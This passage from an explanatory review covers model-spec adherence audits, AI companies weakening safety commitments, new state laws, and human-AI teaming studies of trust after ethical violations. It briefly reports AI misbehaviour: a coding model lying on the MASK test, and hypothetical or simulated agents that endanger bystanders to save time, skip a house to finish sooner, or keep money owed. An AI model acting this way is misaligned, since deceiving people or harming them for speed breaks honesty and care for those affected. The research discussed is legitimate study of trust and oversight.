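This is a strong argument against relying on principles alone, but it doesn't show that they are useless. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that AI principles are often vague, but proposes using them as a "North Star" for audits. Until there are more universal standards, a company's auditors can check before release whether a system meets the company's own declared principles. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, makes a similar case for letting the public check. If a developer describes how its chatbot should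 treat children, parents can decide whether to let their children use it, and users can report behaviour that doesn't match the description.

A declaration may be useful even if it has almost no value as a signal. If the search agent's developer had promised nothing about the agent's footage, nobody could accuse the developer of breaking its word by selling that footage. But as Chan points out, the public gets these benefits only if it has evidence of whether models behave as described.

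### Testing models against their specifications

A principle such as "be fair" is hard to test, but some developers of language models now publish a model specification, or "spec", which describes in detail how they want their models to behave. Under OpenAI's spec, for example, refusals should be short and never preachy. Developers can also use specs in training, a way of putting principles into practice that Mittelstadt could not have considered in 2019.

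In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) carried out the first systematic audit of models against their developers' specs. They divided three documents into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write questions testing each one. They put 20 questions per statement to 16 models and had language models judge whether each answer complied. For their main result, they used each developer's own model to judge that developer's models, reasoning that the models should at least satisfy the spec by that standard. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

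Ahmed and colleagues chose questions that would draw out both compliant and non-compliant answers, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of OpenAI's ordinary answers broke its spec. Google's score is especially doubtful because it measures compliance with rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, and Chan notes that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

Some failures also resulted from problems in the spec. Under OpenAI's spec, models were supposed to help prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice with a disclaimer, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. A medic would probably trust a model more for breaking the rule about generic advice.

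Anthropic's models also complied with OpenAI's spec better overall than OpenAI's own models did. Anthropic presumably didn't train them on a competitor's document, so a model can score well on a spec even if the spec didn't cause its good behaviour. Both companies may want much the same things from a chatbot.

OpenAI has since published its own test, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which uses 596 prompts to cover every policy section of its Model Spec. In one prompt, the developer's instructions limit the model to a single haiku per response, and the user asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

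The older models were at a disadvantage because OpenAI had changed the spec since training them, although Guo and Wolfe think the improvement is partly real. The top-scoring model also graded the answers and might have favoured its own, but researchers had checked the grading instructions against human judgements. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because a trivial breach counts as much as a dangerous one. They used everyday, text-only conversations without trick questions, so the test shows little about how a model behaves as a teammate that uses tools and acts on its own.

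In July 2026, Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 5 scored "particularly high" in the company's own testing of adherence to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent of a spec.

Models follow their developers' principles less well when those principles conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. A model can't both follow this instruction and be honest about the uncertainty.

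Zhang and colleagues then checked whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's spec, using three language models as judges. On a random sample of these requests, at least one of the five models failed to comply 24% of the time, and all five failed about 1% of the time. On requests where the five had given very different answers, those figures were 82% and 5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the spec is probably at fault when models try many different approaches and none complies. They found principles in it that directly contradicted each other. Some of the requests that drew very different answers may also just have been harder.

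The judges often disagreed about what the spec required, and any two of them gave the same verdict only about 70% of the time. Among the requests that divided the models most, all five models failed on 10% if a majority of judges had to object, but on 49% if one objection was enough. A developer and its critics could therefore both sincerely claim to be right about whether a model follows the spec.

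### Did companies keep their commitments?

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies also made promises about their own conduct by signing eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models for dangers and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

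The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run a copy. They averaged 17% on this, and eleven scored zero.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The company may have had good security but not disclosed it, and some signatories mostly don't develop their own models. A point is weak evidence too, because it rests on the company's own account, and the company might have done the same thing without any commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether the commitments changed anything.

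At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise that was much easier to check, agreeing to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most powerful models. Four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the other eight signatories had not.

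*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague to determine whether the company had kept them.

Even when a commitment is precise, people can disagree about whether it applies. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. Gallagher describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on such issues. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it acts as an agent, as coding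 models often do.

Companies can also change their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks. When companies made a material change to an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document 75% of the time. They also added 173 new commitments, so in total they strengthened or added about 250 and weakened, removed or moved 230.

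Zhu then compared the changes with the companies' own changelogs and announcements. Excluding xAI, which published no such accounts, companies did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, including 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. For about half of the changes not clearly identified, the company mentioned the general type of commitment but not how it had changed. For instance, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research originally gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The new version referred only to "historical rates", but the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

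These percentages are less certain than they look because language models did much of the classification, nobody other than Zhu checked it by hand, and the models often gave different answers about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. Zhu also stresses that an unannounced change isn't evidence that the company meant to hide it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies with the help of seven outside reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. The institute has long campaigned for tougher action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received a failing grade, replied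 that the index penalises companies that release their models openly.

Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026. Gallagher quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, but he didn't believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

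This may have been a good reason to drop the pledge, since a pause by one careful company could leave the lead to careless ones. Openly withdrawing a promise also isn't lying. But the pledge was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do once keeping it looked like a disadvantage, and people who had trusted the company because of the pledge lost that reason to trust it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that voluntary commitments are weak because the companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it, and can change the terms on their own.

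### When a declaration becomes a legal duty

Some US states have begun to limit this freedom. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers too little to deter companies this rich.

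OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 led to an early dispute over California's new AI safety law. OpenAI treated this coding model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog, claimed that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it required these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI believed the model could not, but admitted it had no definitive way to test this. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

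From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Older laws may apply as well. US consumer protection law forbids deceptive business practices, which can include breaking public promises. In August 2026, after a safety incident during testing, fifteen state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter warning that it may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The letter does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

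Legal duties change what the medic can learn from a declaration. If every developer has to publish a framework, untrustworthy developers will publish as often as trustworthy ones, so publication will leave her belief at 50%. She would have to look at what the framework promises and whether the developer keeps to it. Penalties should make broken promises rarer, but they also give developers a reason to promise less. Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate compliance could make specs vaguer or lead developers to leave out the hardest requirements.

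Gallagher thinks this has already happened. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. An auditor who checked a company against a document like that would probably pass the company. If 90% of trustworthy developers and 80% of the others could pass such an audit, a pass would raise the medic's belief only to 53%, the same as publishing principles did in the first example. To raise it much further, the audit has to use a standard that untrustworthy developers would struggle to meet.

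The new state laws are also narrow. They apply to developers of the most powerful models, and California's mainly covers catastrophes that kill more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. A small company that makes search drones could probably break all its published ethics principles without violating these laws.

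## What happens to trust when an AI teammate breaks ethical principles?

When a drone company breaks its published principles and no law applies, the people who work with its drones may be the first to notice. Suppose the search agent correctly locates a stranded family, then advises the crew to speed down a narrow street to reach them two minutes sooner. Its own map shows several people wading there, and the boat's wash would knock them over. The medic has good reason to think less of the agent's ethics, but it is less clear whether she should also doubt its marks on the houses.

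### Ratings of trust and ratings of ethics

Textor, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined a similar question in two studies in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teaming*. In Study 1, participants responded to scenarios in which an AI teammate recommended an action that either followed or violated a set of ethical principles. They examined both trust in the teammate and its perceived ethicality, meaning how ethical participants judged its conduct to be.

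The setting was military. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies of human-AI teaming, gives harming civilians and violating non-maleficence, the duty not to cause harm, as examples of the teammate's transgressions. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the same field, also mentions proportionality. In war, this principle forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The agent's advice about the narrow street arguably breaks both principles, since following it would hurt people and gain only two minutes.

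When an AI teammate violated an ethical principle, people trusted it less and saw it as less ethical. How unethical it seemed depended on which principle it had violated, but the loss of trust did not detectably differ between principles.

Trust and perceived ethicality were separate outcomes, and both fell. This is informative because perceived ethicality can fall without trust falling. With a questionnaire like the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which counts moral ratings as part of trust, a violation would lower the "trust" score almost by definition.

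A teammate that only recommends an action also leaves the decision to a person. The medic can ignore the advice about the narrow street, and then nobody gets hurt. If the agent steered the boat itself, the same choice might reduce her trust much more, because she could not stop it. And people who respond to a scenario have never needed the teammate for anything, so they lose nothing by withdrawing their trust.

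### Why trust might not depend on the principle

People may treat any violation as a sign that the teammate will cross a line when doing so helps it finish the job. In that case, they learn most of what they need to know from one violation, whichever principle it broke. Similarly, many people would stop lending their keys to a colleague who stole from the till or read other people's letters, even though these are different wrongs.

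Trust may instead depend on the principle, but too weakly for a study of ordinary size to detect. Trust in a teammate also depends on its skill, so a change in perceived ethicality may affect trust only slightly. In the invented figures below, trust falls 30% as much as perceived ethicality does.

| Invented falls on a seven-point scale | Perceived ethicality | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's advice endangers bystanders | 3.0 | 0.9 |
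| The agent's advice invades people's privacy | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Difference between the two violations | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The number of participants needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of its size. If answers vary equally on both measures, detecting the 0.3-point difference in trust would take about eleven times as many participants as detecting the 1-point difference in ethicality (1 ÷ 0.3² ≈ 11). A study could therefore easily find that both ratings fell and that ethicality depended on the principle, but miss the smaller difference in trust.

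To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a large sample and a direct test of whether the type of violation affects ethicality more than it affects trust. Finding a significant difference on only one measure isn't enough, because the two effects may still be similar in size.

If every violation reduces trust by about the same amount, a developer can't protect its reputation by following only the principles people care about most. But if more serious violations reduce trust even slightly more, the developer can commit more minor ones for the same loss of trust.

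Chen and colleagues describe the result differently, writing that violations, "especially of proportionality", eroded trust. This seems to conflict with the summary by Textor and colleagues, in which the type of violation affected only ethicality. Perhaps trust was lowest after violations of proportionality, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Or Chen and colleagues may have mistaken a result about ethicality for one about trust.

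The original researchers' summary is the better source, since Chen and colleagues cover the study in two sentences and give no figures for their claim. So we don't yet have good reason to believe that proportionality matters more for trust than other principles do.

### A teammate that people still trust to do its job

Participants in Study 2 worked on a team task with a simulated AI teammate that committed ethical violations. The teammate then apologised for the violations or denied them, but neither response repaired the damage to trust. Afterwards the participants discussed the experience in focus groups. They thought worse of the teammate and trusted it less, but felt they could still trust it to perform its tasks.

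Jacovi and colleagues describe trust as the belief that an AI will keep a particular contract. The medic can therefore, without contradiction, stop trusting the agent to look after bystanders and still trust it to find people in houses. A single overall trust rating would fall somewhere in between and wouldn't show which contract she no longer trusted the agent to keep. To find out, someone would have to ask her about each contract or let her explain her rating.

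Whether the medic's remaining trust is sensible depends on why the agent gave the bad advice, which isn't visible from the boat. If the agent's camera detected the people in the street but its route planner ignored them, the fault is in how it chooses between goals, and its marks on the houses may be as accurate as ever. But if the camera missed the people, and they were on the map only because the pilot had put them there, the bad advice is a symptom of poor detection, and the medic should doubt the marks as well.

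Another possible explanation for the focus group comments is that participants kept relying on their AI teammate because the task required it, and later described this as trusting it to do its job. Lab tasks make such reliance fairly easy because no real civilians are at risk. A medic who had seen someone injured because of the agent's advice might not separate its ethics from its skill as readily.

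The focus groups provide weaker evidence of a loss of trust than the scenarios do, because participants may misremember how much trust they had before. They provide better evidence of what trust remained afterwards. Study 1 compared violations with acceptable conduct, and Study 2 gave people a reason to be disappointed. Both methods point to a loss of trust, which is reassuring because they have different weaknesses.

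Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023) studied teams of two humans and an AI teammate, played by a confederate of the researchers, which acted either ethically or unethically in three missions. After each mission, they measured trust in the human and AI teammates through outcomes such as monitoring, confidence and fear. Unethical acts affected nearly all of these outcomes, although trust in the AI had returned to its first-mission level by the third mission.

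That recovery is less impressive than it sounds because the first measurement came after the first mission, when the AI had already acted once. It doesn't show how much people would have trusted a teammate that had done nothing wrong. The choice of outcomes is still useful, since a medic who checks the agent's route more often after the incident in the narrow street has changed how she works, regardless of how she would rate her trust on a questionnaire.

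### The teammate as a child

Why would the same violation reduce trust in a teammate more in one case than in another? In *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming* (2023), Lopez, Textor and colleagues interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewers had a list of topics but could follow up on whatever a pilot said. The researchers then looked for recurring themes.

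The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine teammate that was still developing, so they would feel responsible for its behaviour and might still trust it after an unethical act. But once they felt it had matured, the same kind of act would probably lower their trust.

This suggests that people judge a violation against what they expect of the teammate. If a new search agent recommends the narrow street, the crew might correct it and supervise it more closely. They would have much less sympathy for an agent that had worked with them for two years, because by then they would expect better of it.

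The pilots may have been forgiving partly because they had placed little trust in the agent. If the medic checks every route that a new agent suggests, she barely trusts it yet, so a violation can't reduce her trust much. The mature agent chooses routes unsupervised, so a violation can reduce trust more and do more damage.

An average trust rating would hide these differences between people. Suppose half of a group see the agent as immature and their trust doesn't change after a violation, while the other half see it as mature and their trust falls by two points. The average falls by one point, although nobody's trust changed by that amount. A researcher who saw only the average might conclude that the violation mildly disappointed everyone. Based on the interviews, researchers could ask people how mature they think the agent is, then check whether their answers predict who stops trusting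 it.

*Understanding Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), another mixed-methods study, points to the same gap. Plenty of quantitative work examines trust in human-agent teams, but much less examines how people experience a violation and the attempt to repair trust.

Fourteen interviews can't show how common the parental view is, even among pilots. The pilots were also predicting how they would feel about teammates they would mostly meet in the future. Such predictions are not always accurate. A pilot who expects to be patient with a young machine may not be when it endangers a village. Chen and colleagues describe the interviews as feedback from pilots "interacting with AI teammates", which makes the evidence sound more direct than it was.

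*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports an experiment in which people trusted higher-ranking artificial teammates less than lower-ranking ones. When a shared task failed, they also blamed high-ranking human-like teammates more than low-ranking ones. Low rank seems to protect a machine somewhat, as immaturity did in the pilots' accounts. This makes the pilots' view more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because rank is different from maturity and failing at a task is different from behaving unethically.

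### Who is responsible?

A pilot who takes the parental view and feels responsible for an autonomous wingman's unethical acts may be taking the blame for decisions that other people made. It makes some sense to hold parents responsible for how their children behave because they raised them, but the pilot did not raise the wingman. The developer chose its training data and goals, and the air force decided to buy it.

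Users do bear some of this responsibility. Whoever supervises the search agent should stop it from sending the boat down the narrow street, just as an instructor should stop a student pilot from landing on the wrong runway. But the medic can't correct a flaw in how the agent weighs two minutes against an injury. If she treats the flaw as a stage the agent will grow out of, the developer may never hear about it. Some philosophers fear that developers will blame the machine, but the interviews suggest that developers could also blame the user, and that some users would accept the blame.

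To trust a mature teammate again, the pilots would want to understand how it had processed the situation and would expect it to show that it was improving or planned to improve. But they doubted they could understand a machine's processing. Lopez and colleagues describe a "duality" in which the young teammate is too childlike to bear any moral weight, while the advanced one may be too complex for anyone to follow.

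An AI teammate might go from making crude mistakes to making sophisticated ones that nobody on its team can diagnose. There may be no stage in between at which it is both answerable for its conduct and understandable to the people it answers to. Human trainees do pass through such a stage. A student doctor, for example, gradually takes on responsibility and can explain a bad decision in terms that a senior doctor recognises.

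Software updates make it even harder to judge when an AI is mature. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which an update that improved an AI's accuracy could still make the team perform worse, because users had learned to anticipate the old version's mistakes. Updates could upset moral expectations in the same way. After two years, the medic might consider her agent mature and stop checking its routes. If the developer then replaces the route planner overnight, the agent keeps its name and reputation, but she has no experience with how the new planner chooses routes.

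Forgiving the agent is wise only if it improves. If the developer studies the incident and corrects the planner, the medic's patience was reasonable, and abandoning a good search agent after one bad suggestion would have been a waste. If nothing changes, her patience becomes overtrust. She needs evidence from the agent's later conduct to tell whether it has improved, and can't judge that from her feeling that it is still young.

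People might also excuse a machine because they don't think it acted with intent. According to *Responsible (use of) AI*, it is unclear whether people will attribute an AI's behaviour to benevolent intentions or simply to its programming. The same uncertainty applies to bad behaviour. A medic who blames the programming may not resent the agent, but she might sensibly trust it less than a colleague who had a lapse of judgement, since the program will do the same thing next time.

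### How strong is the wider evidence?

Research on ethics is a small part of the field. Kargarnovin and colleagues sorted 104 studies by the main aspect of teamwork each examined. Performance came first with 24 studies, trust second with 15, and ethics last with five, or about 5%. Yet 12% of the studies concerned aviation, the military or defence, and another 11% concerned emergency response and public safety, where an AI's unethical advice could easily kill someone.

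The five studies are also less independent than they appear. Three of them share several authors, including the study by Textor and colleagues and the forty-team experiment by Schelble and colleagues. All seven authors on the Schelble paper also worked on the Textor paper. The pilot interviews, which are not among the five, come from nearly the same group. A shared approach makes results easier to compare, but any peculiarity in how the group stages a violation could affect all of them. Kargarnovin and colleagues did not formally grade the studies' quality, because the methods varied too much for a single scale.

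The other two studies come from different researchers. Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) used a training scenario for drone operators, with help from a human or an AI expert. According to Kargarnovin and colleagues, people were more willing to accept the AI's advice when it followed ethical principles than when it disregarded them. This agrees with the scenario study and adds a measure closer to reliance. Trust also varied with the expert's autonomy.

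Van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) varied who made the decisions in a simulation of pandemic triage, where there is too little care for everyone. The AI advised while people decided, people passed selected cases to the AI, or the AI had full control. Teams felt more engaged and in control, and followed the guidelines more closely, when the AI only advised or handled selected cases. With full automation they felt less moral pressure, which Kargarnovin and colleagues interpret as disengagement from the ethical stakes rather than relief from work.

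That result is relevant to the pilots' expectation that they would feel responsible for a teammate they supervised. If people who hand over control stop feeling the moral weight of the decisions, the parental attitude may fade just as the agent becomes able to do the most harm. Nobody has tested this directly, and participants in the simulation also found full automation less believable, which may be why they took it less seriously.

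Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude that people treated ethics as a requirement for trusting an AI's advice rather than as a secondary preference. That conclusion is too strong for the focus groups, whose members would still trust an unethical teammate with its tasks. Ethical conduct seems to have been a requirement for only some kinds of trust. The medic may refuse to let the agent choose a route on its own but still send the boat where the agent has found people.

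Many professionals would probably prefer an arrangement like that, since those in another study in the review favoured autonomy that adjusts to particular triggers, such as legal or ethical stakes or the AI's low confidence. The agent could then mark houses by itself and hand over to the medic whenever a route would put bystanders at risk. This only works if the agent can recognise an ethical problem. If it gives no weight to people wading in the street, it won't hand the decision to the medic.

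### What an AI does and what its developer declares

In all the experiments on ethical violations above, the researchers varied what the AI teammate did or recommended, not what its developer had promised. The two are easy to confuse because research on both uses the word "principles". Textor and colleagues used principles to decide which recommendations counted as violations, whereas a company publishes principles to tell people how it intends to behave.

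An agent's conduct is part of its trustworthiness, so participants who trusted a teammate less after a violation were responding to evidence about the teammate itself. These experiments therefore support the view that trustworthiness affects trust, and extend it from accuracy to ethics. They are not evidence that publishing principles raises trust, or that agents behave better when their developers have published principles.

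The experiments on certification labels instead varied what people read about a system, and mostly gave them no conduct to observe. To connect the two kinds of research, an experiment would have to vary both what people read and how the system behaves. The trust ratings in the table below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | The agent keeps the principle | The agent breaks the principle |
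|---|---|---|
| Developer published nothing | 60 | 45 |
| Developer published the principle | 65 | 35 |

In this example, publishing the principle raises trust by 5 points if the agent keeps it and lowers trust by 10 if the agent breaks it. Compared with keeping the principle, a violation lowers trust by 15 points if the developer hasn't published it and by 30 if it has. If *p* is the chance that a user sees a violation, publishing changes average trust by 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 5 − 15*p* points. Publishing therefore raises average trust only if fewer than a third of users see a violation.

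The figure of 35 is a guess and could be too high or too low. People might judge a hypocrite more harshly than someone who never promised anything. OwnYourAI's summary of a study of certified systems gives this some support, since poor performance disappointed people more when the system had a certificate. Kargarnovin and colleagues also report that distrust lasts longer when an AI's reputation conflicts with what its teammates see for themselves. On the other hand, a published principle might limit the loss of trust by persuading the medic that the incident was an accident at a company that means well. If trust in the bottom right corner were 50 instead of 35, publishing would be worthwhile however often the agent misbehaved.

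A machine's statement of its intentions is a little closer to a stated ethics principle than its conduct is. *Responsible (use of) AI* describes research by Lyons and colleagues in which telling people that a robot had benevolent intentions helped most when the robot also had the most freedom to act on them. It gives the example of a rescue robot that tells a victim it wants to help, then passes by because it is following a fixed route it has no authority to leave. The victim will probably react badly to such a promise.

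Developers can make the same mistake. A company might sincerely declare that its drones put human life first, then sell a drone that can't interrupt a survey pattern to report someone on a roof. The principle would be sound and the drone might work as designed, but the people on the ground would reasonably see a broken promise.

These studies also leave open how a violation affects trust in the developer. The researchers asked about the teammate, and in some cases about the human partner, but a violation might do more damage to people's opinion of the developer. That could help explain why the focus groups still trusted the AI with its tasks. If the medic sees the agent as a capable tool from a careless company, she may keep using it but vote against buying another.

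Finally, the researchers made sure that participants knew about the violations. In real work, people can see an agent recommend a dangerous route, but they usually can't see it send footage of their homes to an advertiser. Violations can lower trust only if somebody discovers them. Until somebody found out, a developer that secretly broke its privacy principle would keep the five points in the example above, and the medic's trust would not change.

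## Do ethical failures differ from errors, and can trust be repaired?

Suppose the medic discovers that the search agent marked a house as empty when a family was inside. Its camera may have missed them in the dark, or the agent may have skipped the house to finish its sweep sooner. The family waits just as long for rescue either way. But the medic would probably think worse of an agent that skipped the house, and an apology might not be enough to win back her trust.

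Ethical failures are hard to compare with errors because the two often do different amounts of damage. If people lose more trust in a robot that injures a bystander than in one that takes a wrong turn, they may just be reacting to the injury. To rule this out, Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, proposed a search and rescue task in which a robot's moral and performance failures would be equally large. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022) measures the size of a failure in points, and the person and the team lose as many points from one kind of failure as from the other. Two failures that lose the same number of points may still differ in how wrong they seem, and such an experiment is meant to detect that difference.

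### The same loss for different reasons

The US Air Force ran a similar comparison with money. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) describes a series of studies with 953 people online and 204 in person. Participants played the banker in a game called Checkmate. In each of five rounds, they lent a "runner" between $1 and $7, watched the runner collect boxes in a virtual maze, and got some money back. Depending on the study, the runner was supposedly a person or a human-like robot.

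In the versions with a violation, the runner returned the promised amount in the first two rounds and the last. In rounds three and four it returned only half the loan, so a banker who lent $6 got back $3. The reason for the loss varied.

| Kind of failure | What the runner did in rounds three and four |
|---|---|
| Ability | Ran into buildings and searched areas with no boxes |
| Integrity | Collected as many boxes as before, but broke its promise and kept most of the money |
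| Benevolence | Collected mostly red boxes, which earned money for the runner alone |

Alarcon first tested failures of ability, benevolence and integrity with human runners. Poor ability had the strongest effect on every measure, including ratings of benevolence and integrity. Bankers doubted the honesty of a clumsy runner more than that of one who had broken a promise. They also reacted in much the same way to failures of benevolence and integrity. So the participants mostly did not make the researchers' distinction between competence and morals.

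The studies that compared humans with robots gave mixed results. In person, the robot lost more perceived trustworthiness than the human after failures of ability and benevolence, but not after failures of integrity. Online, the human lost more than the robot after failures of ability. Alarcon concludes that people are biased against robots and that failures of ability hurt much more than the other two kinds. The in-person ratings support the claim of bias, but the online ratings partly contradict it. People in the in-person study also risked less money after every kind of failure, but the drop didn't depend on the kind of failure or on whether the runner was a human or a robot, so their behavior doesn't support the claim of bias either.

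Failures of ability may have had the largest effect because they were the easiest to see. Bankers could watch the runner hit a building, but they never saw how much money it had earned. If it collected plenty of boxes and returned very little, they couldn't tell whether it had cheated them or the boxes were worth less than they thought. Alarcon similarly suggests that robots and humans fared equally after failures of integrity because people had too little information about the cause for their assumptions about machines to matter.

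These assumptions did matter for how benevolent the robot seemed after a violation. Participants who thought a machine either works perfectly or is no good rated it as significantly less benevolent than other participants did. A single failure seems to have made them doubt the machine's intentions as well as its skill.

Keeping a lender's money is also a fairly mild ethical failure, and it harms only the person giving the ratings. An agent that endangers strangers to save time might provoke a much stronger moral reaction.

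### More capable but less moral

*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) measured trust in competence and trust in morals separately in a drone-operator experiment. Its 428 participants had to deliver gas masks near a chemical leak or shoot down a terrorist's drone over a populated area. They had 30 seconds to choose between three locations. In one example, the options were an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87, and a 48% chance of saving 92. The first is the most likely to work but saves about 28 people on average, compared with about 44 for each of the others.

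Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI. Each expert recommended the most likely option twice and the option with the best average result twice. Participants then rated both experts on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which has separate items for capacity and morals.

| Average trust | AI expert | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 5.66 | 5.15 |
| Moral | 4.46 | 5.00 |
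| Overall | 5.36 | 5.11 |

People trusted the AI expert's abilities more than the human expert's and its morals less, even though both gave advice of the same quality. Participants could mark an item as "Does Not Fit", and they did so about 121 times per moral item on average for the AI and 45 times for the human. The scale leaves these responses out of the rating. A low moral rating for an AI may therefore reflect the views of people who think it has bad morals, but not those of people who think it can't have morals at all.

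Lower moral trust did not make people less willing to follow the AI. On the first two decisions, they rejected the AI's and the human expert's choices about equally often. On the fourth, 38% rejected the AI's choice and 43% the human's. This is a little surprising, since the decisions were about who would live. Perhaps people saw them mainly as a problem of weighing probabilities, which they expected an AI to do well. They also held the human expert more responsible for the casualties (4.4 out of 7) than the AI (2.6), with the AI's programmer (3.7) and seller (3.8) in between.

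This experiment doesn't support the two findings that Kargarnovin and colleagues attribute to it. Neither expert gave clearly bad advice, so the experiment could not have compared ethical advice with unethical advice, and the expert's autonomy had no significant effect on trust. The experiment shows that people can distinguish an AI's competence from its morals when nothing has gone wrong, but not whether they still do so after a failure.

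### Forty teams and an unethical teammate

Schelble and colleagues had forty teams, each made up of two people and an autonomous teammate, complete three missions in a simulated environment. In each mission, the autonomous teammate did something ethical or unethical, then offered an apology or a denial. The researchers measured participants' trust in the whole team, in the autonomous teammate and in the other person. They also measured how ethical participants thought the autonomous teammate was and how well the team performed.

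Teams with an unethical teammate trusted it significantly less and trusted the team less. They saw the teammate as substantially more unethical. Neither the apology nor the denial effectively restored trust, which agrees with what Textor and colleagues found in their focus groups.

The study doesn't show that apologies never work after an ethical violation. If the researchers divided the forty teams evenly between ethical and unethical teammates and between apologies and denials, each combination had ten teams. Comparing ten teams with ten others would reliably detect a difference between apology and denial only if it was very large, about 1.3 standard deviations. Every team also heard either an apology or a denial, so we don't know how much people would have trusted a teammate that said nothing.

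The apology was also weak, because the unethical teammate acted unethically again in the next mission, which gave people good reason to ignore later apologies. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people rejected the apologies because the violations were ethical failures or because they kept happening. To find out, researchers could compare a single ethical violation with repeated ones, and do the same for errors.

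### Ethics and team performance

The team's score was unrelated to how ethical the teammate was, but teams with an unethical teammate finished faster. This is not very surprising, because many ethical rules forbid shortcuts. For example, if the search agent doesn't account for people wading in the street, it can recommend quicker routes.

This suggests that teams can perform well with a teammate they distrust, at least for three missions. So judging teams by ordinary performance figures can miss an ethical problem or even reward it. A rescue service that compared agents by survivors found and minutes taken might choose the agent that endangers bystanders, unless it also measured harm to them.

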